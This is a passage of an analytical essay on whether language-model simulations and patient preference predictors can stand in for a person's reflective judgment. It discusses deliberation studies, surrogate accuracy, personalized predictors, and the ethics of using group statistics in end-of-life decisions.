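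Fine-tuning the model on other groups' discussions reduced the twins' convergence to 0.06 and brought their changes of opinion closer to the real ones, even on topics absent from the training data. This gives some support to Leike's idea of learning from recorded deliberation. But most of the benefit could have come from learning that people rarely change their opinions much, which lowers the average error without helping the model predict who will change. The discussions were also between strangers, in sessions of at most half an hour, with no balanced briefing, so the final answers are only modest evidence of anyone's reflective view.

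Chatbots shift toward the other person's view just as easily when they talk to real people. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), talking to a chatbot changed people's opinions hardly more than reading static statements did. The chatbot's own position moved by a further 1.2 points on the rating scale, which accounted for most of the narrowing between the two sides. A model whose position shifts this easily is a poor stand-in for Ruth unless its training or prompt corrects this.

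### More than one place to end up

All these comparisons assume that each person has one reflective view to predict, but they may not.

Suppose the palliative-care doctor speaks first on Saturday. Ruth decides that the safeguards would have protected her husband, and she spends the rest of the weekend asking how to make them work. In another version of the programme, the first speaker is a disabled man who fears that a right to die would turn into an expectation. By the time the doctor speaks, Ruth is listening for the cases the safeguards miss. Both programmes have the same speakers and arguments. If she says yes at the end of one and no at the end of the other, there is no single answer to what Ruth would think on reflection.

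Besides the order of reflection, the company people grew up in might affect what they would want. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* quotes a description of coherent extrapolated volition whose goal includes what people would want if they "had grown up farther together".

The third poll that Goyal and colleagues studied offers some evidence on this. In it, 617 participants from American colleges discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 small groups. Language models rated every statement in the transcripts for how far it supported the proposal, on a scale from 0 to 2, and for whether the speaker backed it up with examples or anecdotes. Groups whose discussion was rated half a point more supportive moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a ten-point scale. Even people who never spoke about a proposal tended to move with their group. The link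 between the discussion and the change in opinion was stronger where speakers offered more examples and anecdotes, while new ideas made no detectable difference.

The organisers assigned people to rooms at random, so it is plausible that many of them would have reached a different view in another room. The analysis can't prove this, because a room may have sounded supportive after the briefing had already persuaded its members. But if anecdotes do carry this much weight, Ruth's conclusion depends partly on who happened to sit at her table and how their mothers died.

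Researchers can define Ruth's reflective view as her answer after one particular weekend programme. That makes the prediction testable, but they would have no more reason to choose that programme than another fair one. They can instead predict what share of fair programmes would lead her to say yes, for example seven in ten. Or they can count only the conclusions she would reach after every fair programme, and accept that she has no reflective view on some questions.

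The order in which a person learns the facts matters more for some questions than for others. Someone who wants a diamond will choose the box that contains it, whatever order they learn the facts in. Their view on assisted dying may depend a good deal on the order, because the question involves weighing one kind of harm against another. Longer reflection doesn't obviously help. Leike observes that people's values tend to change as they become better educated and more critical, and he leaves open how to inform a simulated person without pushing them down one path.

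### A test that could settle it

A convincing test would compare a model with simpler ways of predicting each person's final answer in a real deliberation. Several hundred people would give their first answer and write a page explaining it. Before the event, the researchers would record the model's predictions, made using the briefing and the programme. Afterwards, they would compare the accuracy of those predictions with that of at least two simpler methods. The first assumes that nobody changes their answer. The second takes each person's first answer and adds the average change among other participants with the same profile.

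Neither rival is enough, because first answers contain noise. Someone who gave an unusually low rating on a bad day will tend to give a higher one next time, with or without deliberation. Goyal and colleagues measured this pull towards the middle as the correlation, with its sign reversed, between people's first answers and their later changes. If answers are about equally spread out both times, that number, m, gives the correlation r between first and second answers:

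m = √((1 − r) / 2), so r = 1 − 2m²

In the 2022 poll, the median m was 0.591 for people who deliberated and 0.582 for those who didn't, which implies that the correlation r between a person's first and second answers was only about 0.3 in both groups. If the average doesn't move, predicting no change has an expected squared error of 2(1 − r)σ², or 1.4σ², where σ² is the variance of people's answers, while predicting the average answer for everyone has an error of σ². So a model could beat "no change" simply by predicting that everyone moves towards the middle, as simulated debaters tend to do anyway.

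The test therefore needs a stronger baseline, a straight line fitted to other participants' first and second answers, which allows for this pull. In the 2022 poll its error would have been about 0.91σ². A model that predicts better than the line has learned something about who changes and why. A control group that takes the surveys without deliberating would show how much change the event caused, and a further survey a month later would show how much of each final answer lasted. The organisers could also randomise the order of the speakers. If similar people reached different conclusions after hearing the speakers in different orders, that difference would limit how well anyone could predict a reflective view without knowing the order.

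The researchers should run the model once with the demographic profile alone and once with each person's written reasons added. The profile alone can't distinguish Ruth from Joan, because they share the same one. To test whether the reasons help, the researchers could swap predictions among people with the same profile and check whether the predictions then match what each person thinks on reflection less closely.

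No published study seems to have combined all of this, but much of the material exists. The individual answers from America in One Room are public, so researchers could compare a model with the simpler predictions on 72 questions, though the model may have seen published results of the poll. *DEBATE* includes people's written reasons but no balanced briefing. Participants in America in One Room did get a briefing, but the profiles that Wali and Tayyab used don't include anyone's reasons for their first answer.

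## Whether evidence about a group may speak for a person

Even if a study showed that age, sex, religion and schooling predict what people would conclude on reflection, someone would still have to decide whether to treat such a prediction as the person's own judgment. Doctors and philosophers have argued about this for almost twenty years, because hospitals regularly make decisions for patients who can no longer say what they want.

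Suppose Ruth has a severe stroke and her doctors must decide whether to keep her on a ventilator. If she had written an advance directive, a document stating what treatment she would want, they would follow it. Most people never write one, so doctors usually ask a surrogate, typically a relative, for a "substituted judgment", the decision the patient would make. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that doctors should act on the answer. A demographic prediction can help answer the factual question, but people disagree about whether the moral claim still holds when the answer comes from statistics about others.

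### How often relatives are wrong

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma, and their surrogates tried to guess the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand made no difference to accuracy. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), such discussions seem mainly to reduce the number of surrogates who say they don't know. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were considerably more accurate.

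These percentages can look better than they are, for the same reason that a digital twin's accuracy can. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates what the patient would want after a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would choose a clot-dissolving drug over no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so guessing that every patient wanted it would have been slightly more accurate. Agreement between surrogates and patients on that question was little better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.18), and on a question about joining a clinical trial it was no better than chance (−0.02).

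### Rid and Wendler's predictor

Shalowitz and colleagues wondered whether data about other people could do as well as a relative. From existing opinion surveys they derived a simple rule. It predicts that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. On the scenarios where they could make the comparison, Shalowitz and colleagues found that the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (These scenarios were probably easier than most.)

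The rule used no demographics, so it would give the same answer for Ruth, Joan and a 25-year-old graduate. Its success therefore doesn't show that knowing a patient's age or religion helps predict what they want.

Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*, proposed a more detailed "patient preference predictor". A representative sample of adults would answer 110 to 130 questions. Some would ask whether the respondent would want treatment in a given situation, specifying their mental condition, the burden of the treatment, and the likely result, with its probability and duration. Most of the others would be about the respondents themselves. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which treatment preferences, then predict what a new patient would want.

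Those characteristics include age, sex, income, political views, attitudes to death, valued activities and experience with incapacitated people. The predictor is therefore only partly demographic, although a hospital treating an unconscious stranger might know little beyond the demographics. Rid and Wendler propose that surrogates and clinicians use it together, and only when they know neither what the patient would want nor which treatment is medically best.

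### The patient's own reasons

Suppose the predictor gives a 90% chance that Ruth would refuse the ventilator, based on her being 74 and living in a farming county. Ruth would have thought about her husband's last year of life, and would never have treated her age or county as a reason to refuse. Critics such as the philosopher Stephen John argue that a prediction of this kind fails to respect her even if it is correct. In the strongest version of the objection, doctors should consider only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient took, or would have taken, into account.

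Supporters reply that respecting Ruth's wishes means getting them right. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, compare the predictor with a surrogate who knows what the patient wanted but not why. If Ruth had told her daughter last month that she would refuse a ventilator, but hadn't explained why, few people would object to the doctors acting on it. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either.

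This answers the demand for reasons well, but it doesn't fully defend group evidence, because the daughter's report still comes from Ruth even though it contains no reasons.

Ruth might also care how her doctors work out what she wants. Some patients might hate the idea of a computer inferring their wishes from their age and religion, even if its inferences were correct. The available evidence suggests most people would accept some use of a predictor. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea, though they thought surrogates should decide how to use it. The other five said they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests and had no use for a prediction of what the patient would choose.

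### A predictor trained on one person

Earp and colleagues proposed a "personalized patient preference predictor", or P4, to meet these objections. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records, recorded conversations with doctors and answers to questions about treatment. The patient could also play games designed to reveal how they weigh things like a longer life against independence.

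Earp and colleagues give the example of S, a 26-year-old woman with a severe brain injury, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population predictor might indicate that most women like her would refuse it, while S's own writing might show that she would want it. The personalized predictor is meant to help with such exceptions, and with situations that no survey has covered. Earp and colleagues also hope it could estimate how certain the patient would be and how much she would want her family involved.

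A model fine-tuned on a patient's record can predict what that particular patient would want only if it uses the record. The bioethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox warn that it might instead give the view most common in its original training data. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) argues that the model is unnecessary if the record contains evidence of what the patient would want, because people can read that evidence directly, with the date and context that fine-tuning discards. The model can't distinguish a joke from a serious statement, or last week's message from one written ten years ago. If the record contains no such evidence, the model is unhelpful, because it will still answer in the patient's style but the content will come from population patterns. Marchegiani proposes instead a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements and show them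 word for word.

The dilemma is less clear-cut in practice. Ruth may have written long letters about her husband's illness without ever mentioning ventilators. A search tool could find the letters, but her family would still have to infer her view of ventilators from them, and relatives are wrong about a third of the time. A model might make that inference better. But it might also fall back on group averages without showing it, and a family reading its fluent answer couldn't tell whether it was based on Ruth's letters or on what the average churchgoer thinks.

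In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply that developers can adjust how strongly a model reflects personal data and test the result. The model could also cite its evidence, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to live like a friend's father after a stroke. The family could check that the email exists and judge how much it matters, but they still couldn't be sure that it led to the model's prediction.

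Other critics doubt that Ruth's emails and posts show what she would want when seriously ill. Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, point out that people often say they would rather die than live with a spinal cord injury, yet many who have one find life better than they expected. A model that correctly predicted what people say beforehand would reproduce their mistaken expectation. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026), about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences in ways that are hard to predict.

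Earp and colleagues accept part of this criticism. In their 2026 paper, they say the aim is to find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have chosen differently out of fear. A morbid fear of needles, for instance, shouldn't rule out intravenous drugs. This is close to predicting a reflective view. But researchers usually check a predictor against what healthy people say about imagined illnesses, and those are mostly first answers.

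### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues built the first machine-learning version of the population predictor. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographics, another information likely to be in health records, and a third more information about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

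Code & Cure's *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, a podcast episode about the study, reports that the partners were right around 58% of the time. Some partners answered that they didn't know, which a model trained to predict yes or no never does. The hosts also report that facts such as age and sex influenced the predictions more than people's stated values did. That supports using demographics, at least for resuscitation. But an accuracy of 70.6% is hard to judge without knowing how many participants gave the more common answer.

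Language models may not use personal evidence well even when it is directly relevant. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 examples of a person's own moral choices and asked them to predict that person's further choices. The examples made little or no systematic difference. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples reached 82% accuracy when people had to pick a side and 76% when they could be undecided. The language models therefore failed to use information in the examples that was enough to predict the person's choices.

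A National University of Singapore prototype of the personalized predictor learns from a patient's choices in structured scenarios. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and the system, but it gives no sample size and doesn't compare the system with relatives or with a rule that treats everyone alike.

In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues also cite the interview simulations by Park and colleagues, and say that an accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. The unadjusted accuracy was about 69%, hardly more than the 68% for surrogates, though the questions were very different.

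None of this work has reached patients. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that no hospital had adopted a predictor 18 years after the original proposal. *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* (2025) describes plans to test one with data from Harborview, a Seattle hospital. The researcher, Ahmad, can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can later say whether it was right. The test might therefore reveal little about patients who never recover, for whom a hospital would need the predictor most.

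### Being treated as an individual

In *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), a work on discrimination, the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson sets two conditions for treating someone as an individual. Anyone judging a person must give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of how that person has used their autonomy to shape their life. If the judgment concerns the person's choices, it must not disparage their ability to make those choices for themselves.

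Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *We Are All Different* (2011), questions the contrast between statistical and individual evidence. When Ruth's daughter infers from the year of nursing what Ruth would want, she relies on how people usually respond to such experiences. Similarly, the third Swiss model counts as personalized because it uses facts about a patient's values, but it learned from other people what those facts imply. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that using statistics is compatible with treating someone as an individual, as long as one doesn't ignore other relevant information that is reasonably available.

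Both philosophers' arguments usually concern conduct, as when police stop and search a young man because men like him commit more crimes. The search burdens him for other people's benefit. A prediction about Ruth's ventilator is meant to benefit Ruth, so that objection mostly doesn't apply.

Eidelson's first condition matters more here, however, because what Ruth would want depends heavily on what she has made of her life. A hospital that consults a database while her daughter sits in the waiting room fails this condition, even if the database is right. The condition covers only available evidence, so a hospital that has looked for relatives and letters and found none still meets it. Religion also differs from age because Ruth has chosen to go to church most Sundays for decades, whereas she had no choice about her age.

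Whether the doctors meet the second condition depends on what they conclude about Ruth. They can conclude that she would probably refuse, since most people like her would, but they would disparage her if they thought a churchgoer couldn't have worked out a different view.

### The blue bus

Courts face a similar problem with bare statistical evidence. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, uses a standard example in which a blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99% of the blue buses in town, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. The Blue Bus Company is still much more likely to be responsible, yet most American courts would not find against it on this evidence. Legal scholars generally want evidence about the particular bus that hit the car.

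Sharadin then imagines a patient whose advance directive refuses palliative care. The hospital gives it anyway, because 99.94% of people with the same demographics want it. (Nobody proposes using a predictor this way.) The patient seems to have a complaint, but it's hard to say what it is, since the demographic evidence may be a more reliable guide than the directive to what the patient wants.

The arithmetic supports Sharadin. Suppose one person in a thousand mistakenly states the opposite of what they want on the form. Among 100,000 people with this profile, 99,940 want the care, and about 100 of them refuse it by mistake. Of the 60 who don't want it, nearly all refuse it correctly. So about 160 people refuse on paper, and 62% of them want the care. The directive has cut the probability that a person wants the care from 99.94% to 62%, but overriding it is still more likely than not to match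 what they want.

Sharadin considers two responses. One is that bare statistics lack something that a decision requires, perhaps because of the patient's autonomy. The other is that the discomfort with relying on them is a mistake. Sharadin argues that we should choose the same response for hospitals as for courts.

There are reasons to treat them differently. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher observe in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012) that statistics of this kind would be the same whatever the defendant had done, so courts that relied on them would give people less reason to obey the law. Ruth's age and county would also be the same whatever she thought about ventilators, but the point about incentives doesn't apply to her, because nobody is trying to deter her from holding a view. A court can also dismiss a claim when the evidence is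 too weak, but Ruth's doctors have no neutral option, because keeping her on the ventilator and taking her off it are both decisions about her.

Sharadin's patient also differs from Ruth in having already decided. A directive is a choice as well as evidence of what someone wants, so a hospital that overrides it takes that choice away. When a patient has left no instructions, a prediction doesn't override any choice. The objection is therefore strong when group evidence is used to overrule a person, and much weaker when it is used as a last resort. For the same reason, the medical case gives little support to a polling firm or an AI developer that predicts Ruth's judgment when it could ask her.

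### What a hospital could do

The best reason for a hospital to refuse to use demographics at all is that group differences may reflect how hospitals have treated people as well as what those people value. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. A predictor trained on such orders could base its prediction for an unconscious Black patient on a distrust of doctors that the patient never felt.

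The best reason against a ban is that patients without relatives would lose what may be the only evidence of their wishes. Doctors would then decide for them, and several studies have found doctors even less accurate than surrogates at predicting what patients want. A rule that makes the same prediction for everyone, like the one from 2007, would reduce that loss. A ban would also be hard to enforce with a personalized language model, which can often infer a patient's age, sex and religion from their emails.

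Alternatively, the hospital could start from demographics as weak evidence and let evidence about the individual override them. Similarly, epocrates' *Patient preferences vary widely with clues by age and sex* (2026), summarising a large survey, suggests that when patients can still speak, demographic patterns can help a doctor decide where to begin a conversation but can't replace it.

The main objection is that evidence about the individual may not override the group evidence. The models in the kidney study barely responded to a person's own choices, and digital twins tend to drift back towards the group. Families may also find it hard to dispute a numerical prediction. A hospital that adopts this policy should first check that its predictions change when a patient's own statements contradict them.

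A hospital could also show people the prediction while they can still correct it. Earp and colleagues (2026) credit Ballantyne and Style with the idea that a personalized predictor could draft an advance directive for the person to edit or approve. This has a moral advantage that greater accuracy can't provide, because once Ruth has approved the draft, the doctors are following her decision.

The best reason not to rely on people to check the draft is that anyone already unconscious can't do it, and many others may never look. Those who do may approve whatever sounds reasonable, particularly if it imitates their own way of writing. Someone who signs after reading for two minutes has also given only a first answer.

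The draft would be easier to correct if it included reasons. Suppose Ruth's draft says she opposes assisted dying because only God may end a life, but her actual reason has to do with her husband. If the draft gave only the conclusion, she would approve it without noticing the mistake. Seeing the reason, she could correct it, and whoever had to speak for her later would know what kind of evidence might have changed her mind.
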